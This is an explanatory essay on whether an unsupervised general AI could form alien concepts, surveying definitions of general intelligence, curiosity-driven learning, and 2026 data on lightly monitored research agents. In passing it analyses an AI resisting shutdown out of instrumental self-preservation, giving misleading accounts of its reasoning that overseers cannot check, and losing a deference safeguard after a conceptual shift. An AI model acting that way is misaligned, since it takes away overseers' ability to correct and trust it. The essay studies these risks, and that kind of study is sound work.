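# Could an unsupervised general intelligence form ideas very different from ours, and would that make it dangerous?

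## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could pursue many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings, including unfamiliar ones. Some writers on AI suspect that such a machine, if left to learn by itself, would come to understand the world in terms that no human uses. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, a 2024 chapter by the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, describes a small case of this. Average lifespans in a community have been falling and nobody can work out why, so people feed a data-mining system everything they have: medical and hospital records, weather patterns, economic indicators, crime reports, social media activity and GPS traces of traffic. The system identifies one crucial factor, which it finds at work in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system.

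The factor might be a parasite that doctors already know, or an undetected disease that only needs a name. But it might also be a cause that fits none of the categories people have, such as "disease" or "violence", so that they would struggle to say even what sort of thing they were looking for. The system could be right about the cause, and the people who asked would still not know what it had found.

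### The argument in five premises

People chose the question in the lifespan case, but the larger worry is about a machine that chooses its own questions. The argument for that worry, as reconstructed here, has five premises. They come from different writers, some of whom reject other premises in the argument.

1. People can build a general intelligence.
2. Acting without supervision, it would choose for itself what to learn.
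3. Its ideas could come to differ greatly from human ones.
4. People might then be unable to predict what it will do, to instruct it or to check its work.
5. If it were also powerful, this would be a danger of a kind that other technologies do not pose.

"Without supervision" can mean that nobody supplies the machine's examples, that nobody sets its goals, or that nobody watches it work. Premise 2 is mainly about goals. Whether anyone watches the machine is a separate matter, since engineers could watch every step of a machine that picks its own subjects, or leave one alone to work through a list they gave it.

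Premises 3 and 4 are worded only as "could" and "might", so the argument shows that the outcome is possible but not how likely it is. A forecast would require estimating the probability of each step given the steps before it. If each of the five had a 70 percent chance, the whole chain would have about a 17 percent chance. A low probability for the chain would not make AI safe, because a machine with entirely ordinary ideas could still do great harm if it had a bad goal or if somebody used it for a bad purpose.

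### Where the worry comes from

Parts of the argument are older than most of the technology. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, said in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The mathematician Good (1966) explained why this might happen fast. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (This would help only if people understood what it told them, which premise 4 puts in doubt.) Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in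 *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that extraterrestrials would think much as people do, because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and because a few ideas, such as those of arithmetic, are so much simpler than any alternative that every evolving mind will find them. He called his own arguments very weak and allowed that they might hold only for the earlier stages of a mind's development. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), by contrast, asked readers of *The Superintelligent Will* to picture the space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small, tight cluster, with Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours. An artificial mind could be almost anywhere else in that space. His book *Superintelligence*, published two years later, brought the worry to a wide public.

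### How the machines learn

Today nearly all the leading systems are neural networks, and the way engineers make them bears on premise 3.

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph. The weights determine how the calculation combines these numbers at each stage, and the output is another set of numbers, which engineers read as "duck" or "goose". The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. Training adjusts the weights. A program compares the network's answer with the correct one and works out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with more photographs until the network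 can tell ducks from geese.

No one writes down what a duck is at any point in this process. The network learns a way to tell the two birds apart, which is stored in its weights and may or may not rely on the features a person would look at.

Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it correct answers. The system tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can learn a board game this way from its wins and losses alone. Because the score measures how well the system did, not how a person would have done it, the system has more room to find methods that nobody had thought of.

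A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Engineers usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems. A language model becomes an agent when it is given tools, such as a web browser or a place to run programs, and allowed to take one action after another towards a goal.

Language models learn from what people have written, which might make them seem unlikely to form strange ideas. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, from a University of Chicago website on existential risk, considers the view that anything that learns a human language also picks up the concepts in it, and finds it partly correct. Cappelen and Dever are more doubtful. A system may print the sentence "Lucie is high risk", but showing that the output *means* that Lucie is high risk takes a further, controversial argument. The system could be using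 English words to express meanings of its own. They offer this as a philosophical possibility and do not claim to have caught a language model doing it.

### Concepts, beliefs and values

The word "idea" in premise 3 covers three different things, and the argument is easier to judge with them apart.

A concept is a way of grouping things that a mind uses to predict, reason and act. In the lifespan case, the concept groups the patients, the birds and the high-pressure system by a shared factor. A belief is something the mind takes to be true, for example that this factor is shortening lives in the community. A value is something the mind treats as worth bringing about, such as longer lives for the people there.

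Any one of these can be strange while the others stay ordinary. If the system had reported that the migrating birds were killing people, the belief would have been startling, but it would have used only familiar concepts, and a doctor would have known how to test it. A machine could also share all our concepts and have only true beliefs, yet have as its one final goal counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom gives this example to argue that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He draws support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom adds that his own claim could hold even if Hume were wrong.

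The distinction between a new belief and a new concept matters most for what follows. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* illustrates it with a dog. Someone who learns that Fido exists gains a belief about one more thing of a known kind, whereas someone who concludes that the category of dogs was always an illusion changes the kinds of thing they use to make sense of the world. The essay uses the term "ontological shift" only for this larger change.

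Such a shift can disturb a value that nobody changed, because a goal refers to things in the agent's model of the world. An agent whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips must have paperclips somewhere in its model. If paperclips drop out of the model, it is no longer clear what the goal means. The same could happen to a safeguard. Engineers might build a machine that defers to human beings, and the machine might later stop treating "human being" as a real kind of thing and do something bizarre, possibly catastrophic. The essay leaves open how much of a problem this would be in practice. It is a thought experiment about future agents, and nobody has observed the problem at that scale.

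### What people could no longer do

Premise 4 bundles three abilities together, and the case for losing each of them is different.

Instruction looks the most vulnerable to a difference in concepts. Cappelen and Dever use the example of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by inaction, to let one come to harm. Nobody can build exactly that law into a machine that lacks the concepts of injury and harm. They suggest that people might instead look among the machine's own concepts for one that depends on facts about human flourishing, and state the rule in terms of that. More generally, they hold that people could find ways to communicate with a machine whose contents were alien. They therefore do not accept premise 4 in its strong form, even though they supply the best example for premise 3. They describe their remedies as exploratory and try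 none of them on an actual system.

Unfamiliar concepts would make a machine's reasoning harder to check. The Chicago essay compares the problem to that of a modern physicist who turns up in the year 500 with a bag of electronics. Even an honest and patient physicist would have a very hard time explaining how any of it worked. Anyone checking a machine that reasoned in some exotic physics would be in the position of the physicist's audience. The machine could describe its reasoning, but they would have trouble telling a true account from a misleading one. Unfamiliar concepts would also hinder interpretability, the field in which researchers try to read a network's reasoning directly from its internal workings.

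Bostrom argues that a machine can have utterly inhuman goals and still be predictable, for three reasons. Its designers may know what goal they gave it. If they copied it from a human brain, it may keep human motives. And almost any goal gives an agent reasons to want certain intermediate things, such as its own continued existence, so an observer can guess at some of its conduct without knowing the goal. This last method works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice the reasons they have, but it gives only an outline of what an agent will do. An agent with a reason to keep existing also has a reason to resist being switched off, so a machine could be predictable in the respects that matter and still be dangerous.

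### The systems of late 2026

How close are the first two premises to being true? On the first, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made a large claim. When it released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 it described the model as likely marking the onset of AGI, as Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, reported. By AGI the company means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a claim about paid work, made by the seller, and it is a different thing from the ability to pursue any kind of goal in an unfamiliar setting. (What general intelligence is, and whether the notion makes sense, is itself in dispute.)

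The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. OpenAI rates it "High" for AI self-improvement in its own safety assessment, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Researchers at METR, an outside organisation that tests what AI systems can do, also see fast progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

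OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most detailed figures on autonomy, covering the company's own researchers and the coding agents they use. The company estimates how often an agent finishes a task without help, and sorts the tasks by how long a person would need.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

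Agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of cases when monitoring a training run, 35 percent when launching one, and 25 percent when writing code for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement since March may also come from researchers changing which tasks they give the agents (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

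Researchers picked all of these tasks. An agent's 46 percent completion rate is evidence about premise 1, but it is very little evidence about what the agent would study if nobody gave it a task.

Evidence on where the ideas come from is thinner, and it comes from what researchers told their own employer. Those who worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, credited people with every idea they named as central to GPT-6 Astra, though models helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports, some of the same group described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still traced every idea they named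 to a person. Some of those interviewed complained that the agents lack taste in research and produce poor work that needs close review, while one had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

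## What general intelligence is, and whether it is a coherent target

Researchers disagree about what would count as a general intelligence, and a few think nothing could. That view matters for premise 1, because nobody can set out to build something whose description makes no sense. Most existing definitions are based on how well a system performs across every possible environment, how quickly it learns new skills, or how much of an educated person's range of abilities it covers.

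### Doing well in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence, summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that summary into a formula.

In their set-up, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent always tries to collect reward, but the reward can depend on anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, so different environments can set different goals. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar when it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after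 a while and change its guess.

The agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and picks the next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
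- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Legg and Hutter needed weights because there are infinitely many environments and no way to count them all equally. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a polynomial can give the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that relies on simple patterns can still lose. In Legg and Hutter's example, a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one, handing it over for a yes and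 keeping it for a no. Any intelligent player will be answering yes every time by the thirteenth note, but the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A player who missed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, which is why their score averages over environments.

The weights strongly favour breadth. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, so a specialist that earns the full reward of 1 there and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A mediocre all-rounder that earns only 0.1 in each of three 5-bit environments scores about 0.009, more than nine times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even a trivial pattern outside chess. They were unsure where humans would rank. Much of the human brain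 is set up to process signals from the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with it.

AIXI gets the top score for universal intelligence. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so a finite system can at best approach that score.

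The most damaging objection is that $K$ measures program length, which depends on the programming language or, formally, on the "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter admitted that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

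Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of weights. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and the other leads to "hell", where it is always 0. The definition allows weights that give this single environment 99.9 percent of the total. Every agent that starts with the lucky action then scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever they would do elsewhere. If the weights instead favour an environment with the two actions swapped, the ranking reverses. More generally, they proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on its own machine,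 can score close to zero on another. They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

One defence, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes for prediction, is that forecasts stop depending on the choice of reference machine as the data grows. A strange machine can produce any forecast after a short sequence of data, but feeding in everything that science already knows would make the sequence long from the start. This defence works for a system that only observes, but Leike and Hutter give a counterexample for one that acts. Suppose an agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from some fixed routine will land it in hell. As long as the routine brings in a reasonable reward, the agent never departs from it, so however long it runs, it never sees the evidence that would correct the belief.

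Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, so Legg and Hutter's guess about simple machines could still be right. But nobody has found an acceptable definition of a natural machine. One proposed definition would have used a stable average over all machines, based on how easily each can imitate the others, but no such average exists. Another would admit only machines that a given machine can imitate with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the given machine.

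Other critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

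Another practical problem is that no program can compute $K$ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a test, and they offer an approximation. Legg and Hutter argued that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no pattern, but in practice they can check only for some patterns. This seems a fair reply, but it doesn't help with the reference machine, where it is unclear what the right answer would be even with unlimited computing power.

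### Learning new skills quickly

A giant table of ready-made answers could in principle score very high on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They say that what is inside a machine doesn't matter to them if it works well in a huge range of environments. François Chollet, an AI researcher, wanted a measure that depends on how a system acquired its skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system gains skill over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones.

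Two programs might play a card game equally well, even though one was given an expert's rules of thumb and played ten million practice games, while the other had no such help and played only fifty. They would score the same on a test of playing strength, but the second would score far higher on Chollet's measure. The giant table would score badly on his measure because it starts with every answer and learns nothing.

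Chollet's definition leaves open which range of tasks to use. He wants to measure human-like intelligence, and he concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. "General" can be a matter of degree, as "tall" is, so limited generality is not contradictory, although *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) calls it a contradiction in terms. Testers must still choose the tasks, and two who chose differently could rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders.

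Another worry is that a measure like this may become less informative once it is a public test. Chollet designed a benchmark called ARC, and has suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tests that are easy for humans and impossible for AI. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, suspect that such benchmarks mostly give developers another leaderboard to compete on, with heavy press coverage as an extra incentive. If developers train hard for a particular test, a high score on it is weaker evidence of how quickly their system would learn something else.

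### Matching the range of an educated person

Many researchers use people as the standard for general intelligence instead of an abstract definition, because they consider humans the only clear example of it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". A Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris, which included Legg, separated breadth (how wide a range of tasks a system can perform) from performance (how well it does them compared with people). They proposed levels of AGI, modeled on the official levels for self-driving cars, with a different set of risks at each level of AGI.

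Such standards are appealing because people can apply them. Testers know roughly what an educated adult can do, and they can test a machine for the same abilities. They run into difficulty when they add up the results.

Suppose a test covers ten abilities and marks each out of 100. System A scores 60 on everything, while System B scores 100 on six abilities and 0 on the other four. Both average 60, but A can attempt any task with middling results, while B excels unless a task needs one of the four abilities it lacks. If long-term memory is among the four, B may be useless for a month-long project that A could at least get through. If the tester reports the lowest mark instead of the average, A gets 60 and B gets 0. If the tester keeps the average but gives double weight to B's six strong abilities, B leads by 75 to 60.

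Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that this problem has no principled solution. They consider a tester who sorts all mental tasks into types, weights the types and adds a penalty for serious gaps. If this gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model of intelligence that is about equally plausible will give it a very different number. Their argument is against single scores in general. A defender of human-breadth tests can publish all the marks along with the total, which solves most of the problem for anyone who reads them. But a claim that a system is AGI still requires somebody to decide which gaps are allowed.

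Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why people should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling. People learn languages easily but have a tiny working memory, read slowly and reason poorly about abstract propositions. A test modelled on educated adults makes these strengths and weaknesses part of the standard, and gives no credit for abilities that people lack.

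### No Free Lunch

Some critics think mathematics rules out general intelligence. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, from work that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, it states that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose, for example, that there are four kinds of mushroom, red or brown and spotted or plain, and each kind is either edible or poisonous. A rule for edibility must give a yes or no for each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. If a learner finds out that both red kinds are poisonous and the brown spotted kind is edible, only two of the sixteen rules fit these facts.

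| | Red spotted | Red plain | Brown spotted | Brown plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour decides | no | no | yes | yes |
| Only brown spotted is edible | no | no | yes | no |

Whether a learner guesses "yes" or "no" for the brown plain mushroom, it is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The same is true whatever the first three answers are, because each of the eight possible sets of answers leaves exactly two rules, which disagree about the fourth kind. If all sixteen rules are equally likely, a trained biologist does no better at guessing the fourth kind than someone who always says "no".

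The result depends on the assumption that the rules are equally likely. If the colour rule is three times as likely as its rival, a learner that guesses "yes" will be right 75 percent of the time, and a learner that guesses "no" only 25 percent. Legg and Hutter also weight environments unequally, giving more weight to simpler ones, though which rule counts as simpler depends on the language used to state it. When a critic told them that the theorem made universal intelligence impossible, they replied that it did not apply because they had not given all environments the same weight.

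Their reply is correct about the theorem. The theorem shows that every successful learner relies on assumptions about which problems are likely, but it doesn't limit how many real situations one set of assumptions might fit. If the world is full of regularities of a few common types, a learner that expects those types could do well nearly everywhere.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem more ambitiously, restating it as a point about resources. They argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is a different argument from the theorem, and it assumes that the tasks have little in common. Learning to read helps with law, cooking instructions and chemistry all at once, so a learner doesn't have to split a fixed amount of effort among the three. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can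 improve performance when the tasks share structure. They add that tasks can also interfere with one another inside a network, and that a specialist such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did so well because its designers concentrated on one problem. Researchers have to measure how much tasks help or hinder each other case by case, because they can't work it out from the theorem.

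### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence did not exist and that the concept was "complete BS". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through the tree of possible moves, and that machines are far better at it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men at length.

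Hassabis agreed that in practice any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies. But he said that brains and today's large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. He was also amazed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

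LeCun and Goldfeder replied in their paper that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, which they doubt, brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel general because people cannot perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that beats him.

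The two sides are partly talking about different things. Some very simple devices could run any program if they had unlimited memory. Learning is harder, because the learner has to find the right program from the examples it has seen, so Hassabis's claim depends heavily on his condition about data. A learner that has tasted all four kinds of mushroom needs no assumptions, but if mushrooms had thirty yes-or-no features instead of two, it would have to taste more than a billion kinds.

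The fact that a mind can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules is less damaging to the idea of general intelligence than it sounds. If mushrooms are described by ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible kinds, and the number of possible rules for which kinds are edible has 309 digits. Nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of those rules, but nearly all of them are arbitrary lists with no pattern, so a creature that can't learn them misses very little. The relevant measure is the share of problems with some structure that a mind can handle, and neither side has a figure for it.

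Hassabis seems to have the better evidence on the narrower question of whether human ability stays close to what evolution selected for. Goldfeder and colleagues describe people as superb at adapting within the range of tasks they evolved to address. It is hard to see how designing an airliner falls within that range, unless the range is so wide that "specialised" means little. LeCun's chess example shows that people hit limits, including in activities they invented, but it doesn't show that those limits are narrow.

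### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues set three tests for any definition that a whole field might aim at. It should be feasible, meaning that a finite system could satisfy it; consistent, meaning that anything that meets it really is general; and assessable, meaning that researchers can measure progress towards it. They fault every definition they examine, but list only one fault for each.

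| Definition | Fault | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot give strong ability in all computable environments |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Not consistent | It takes human intelligence as its model of generality |
| A well-educated adult's range (Hendrycks and co-authors) | Not consistent | Human thinking is not general |
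| Broad range with high performance (Morris and co-authors) | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot give direct skill at so many tasks |
| Beating people at most paid work (OpenAI) | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks |

Some of these verdicts are questionable. Legg and Hutter offered a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. The paper lists OpenAI's definition twice, once under OpenAI's name as impossible to assess and once under the Morris group's name as inconsistent. The charge of inconsistency is largely an objection to the word "general". The paper anticipates this reply and argues that a field's choice of words affects what it builds, because researchers who think of humans as general will try to imitate them, and that this goal is too modest.

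The paper's replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI, which could adapt to outdo people at any task they can do and could also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do at all. The measure is how fast it learns something new. This is close to Chollet's definition, as the paper says, but without the word "general" or the use of humans as the standard. The paper leaves others to define "useful", so SAI may be no easier to assess than its rivals until somebody says which non-human tasks count. The definition also covers everything people can do, which is in some tension with the paper's slogan that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. Perhaps the best reading is that one learning method, or a collection of systems working together, would produce a specialist for each job.

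Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would not want SAI as the field's single goal either, because they think AI research should have many specific goals. They complain that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement. They also say developers take on "generality debt" when they promise a system that can do anything and so put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. The paper lists eight things that researchers have meant by generality, including handling many tasks, being trainable for any task, coping with unseen data and accepting many kinds of input. A system could have some of these and lack others. The paper also describes how financial interests can determine the goal. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least 100 billion dollars in profit, which is quite unlike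 OpenAI's public definition.

They consider the reply that researchers should simply define AGI better, and they credit the Morris group with a serious attempt. They admit that they can't rule out a version that avoids all their objections, but they still expect the term to attract hype however carefully anyone defines it. Their argument is about what researchers ought to aim for, and it gives no reason to think that a broadly capable machine is impossible. A company could build one while people still disagreed about what to call it.

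### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists but deny that it is a single quantity. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. No creature covers the whole range. People would fail at almost all their plans in the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust or in interstellar space, and they cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

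They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, in what it does or how it does it, and "strange" to the extent that it differs. They say AI is the strangest intelligence people have met so far, because its makers gave it its goals, it did not evolve, and it runs on quite different machinery. They expect it to keep combining superhuman ability with mistakes that hardly any person would make, and never to pass through a stage where its abilities match the human pattern.

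Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example comes from image recognition. Engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person sees a difference, yet a network that labelled the original correctly will mislabel the altered version. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which indicated that networks fooled in this way are responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Some critics take the errors as proof that the network never understood the picture, but on this view they no more prove a lack of intelligence than optical illusions do in people. A single absurd mistake or a high score on an IQ test is only weak evidence about whether a system has general intelligence.

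### What the dispute changes

The argument about alien ideas needs a machine with breadth. It does not need a universal one. A system that could take on many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones, would satisfy premise 1 even if there were infinitely many problems it could never solve. So the No Free Lunch theorem does not block the premise, and neither does LeCun's attack on the term AGI. The SAI that he and his co-authors recommend would have all the breadth the argument asks for, provided that it was one system and not a set of separate specialists. (Whether it would also choose its own goals is a separate question.)

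Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view challenges Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, because if intelligence is not a single quantity, it is unclear what is supposed to explode. A narrower version of the idea avoids this problem, because it requires only that AI systems good at designing AI build systems that are even better at it. A system could be superhuman at designing AI and still fail at things any child can do. Susan Schneider, the philosopher whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who wait for AI to act just like them before they worry about superintelligence could be caught off guard.

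LeCun's scepticism about general intelligence, if anything, strengthens premise 3, the claim that a machine's ideas could come to differ greatly from human ones. If human intelligence is specialised, human concepts may suit the senses, memory and survival needs of one species, and other minds may have no particular reason to share them. Goldfeder and colleagues make a weaker claim, that there is no reason to expect the most capable AI systems to be good at the same tasks as people. A machine with other tasks, other inputs and far more memory might well benefit from grouping things differently. Hassabis's view tends the other way, because if human brains can learn almost anything given time and data, people have a better chance of understanding whatever concepts a machine forms.

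Specialised abilities need not lead to parochial concepts, however. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, yet nobody needs a new concept to understand its answers. Even creatures with different senses may arrive at the same concepts. A fish that senses electric fields can presumably tell objects apart by how well they conduct electricity. No person can do this by looking, but people developed the concept of conductivity through experiments and instruments, and can now use it to explain what the fish does.

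## Choosing what to learn, without supervision

A machine with the breadth premise 1 requires might still study only what people told it to. Premise 2 holds that, without supervision, it would choose for itself. But supervision can mean supplying examples, setting goals or watching the work, and engineers can drop any one of these and keep the other two.

A chess program can learn entirely by self-play, with no human games to copy. The rules of chess still set its goal, and its makers can watch every game. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, runs on a language model and so depends on human examples. But the language model also proposes the tasks that Voyager attempts, so no person has to choose them, though its makers can still read each proposal.

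Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has AI agents that hardly anyone watches. They learned from human examples and work on the company's projects. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. OpenAI's researchers must also divide their attention among agents. By mid-October, more than two thirds of them were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least sixteen, according to a Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

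To choose its own subjects, a machine needs some rule for deciding what to do next. Taking away the examples or the people watching it doesn't provide that rule.

### Curiosity as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and when no person has set a task, engineers can compute one from the machine's own predictions. The machine guesses what it will observe next, looks, and measures how wrong it was. The simplest curiosity reward is the size of that error. If $e_t(s)$ is the machine's error on subject $s$ at time $t$, the reward for studying $s$ is

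$$r_t(s) = e_t(s)$$

A large error suggests that the machine has yet to understand something. In a maze, it gets almost no reward for returning to a room it has visited fifty times, so an unopened door is worth trying.

Rewarding a machine for its prediction errors causes trouble when something never becomes predictable. If one room of the maze has a television showing random static, each frame is as hard to predict as the last, so the machine could stay in front of the television indefinitely.

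The usual repair is to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in error over some recent period of length $k$:

$$r_t(s) = e_{t-k}(s) - e_t(s)$$

Suppose a machine can study static, a subject it has already mastered, or a new subject on which it has begun to improve.

| Subject | Earlier error | Error now | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
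| Mastered subject | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| New subject | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Under the first rule, the machine chooses the static, and would have done so even when its error on the new subject was still 0.8. Under the second rule, it chooses the new subject. Once its error on that subject levels off, the reward for progress falls to zero as well, and the machine has a reason to switch to something else.

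Learning progress also has weaknesses. The machine has to spend some time on a subject before it can tell whether it is improving, and a subject can look like random noise to a learner who lacks the groundwork. Someone who knows no algebra will make little progress in calculus, and a machine in that position would drop the subject. It would discover its mistake only if it tried calculus again after learning algebra, so a sensible design makes it retry abandoned subjects occasionally.

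This matters for premise 3 because progress depends on the learner. A machine with different senses and far more memory might improve steadily on data that would look like noise to a person. It could then drift towards subjects that people never study, without anyone giving it strange interests. This is an inference from how the rule works, and it shows only that the drift is possible.

### Inventing goals

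A curious machine looks for things it can learn to predict, while other machines set their own goals. They attempt a goal, check whether they succeeded, and use the result to propose the next one. In Voyager, the language model proposes a series of tasks and keeps revising its attempts. When a skill passes a check, Voyager saves it in a library so that later, harder skills can build on it. Voyager adds these skills without changing the language model's weights.

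Engineers have a practical reason to let machines set the order of their own goals. POET, another system that Hughes and colleagues discuss, trains a population of agents, each paired with its own terrain. The program keeps changing the terrains slightly, looks for ones that some agents handle much better than others, and sometimes moves agents between terrains. Some agents eventually crossed terrains that direct training had failed to solve, using skills they had learned on other terrains where nobody would have thought to send them.

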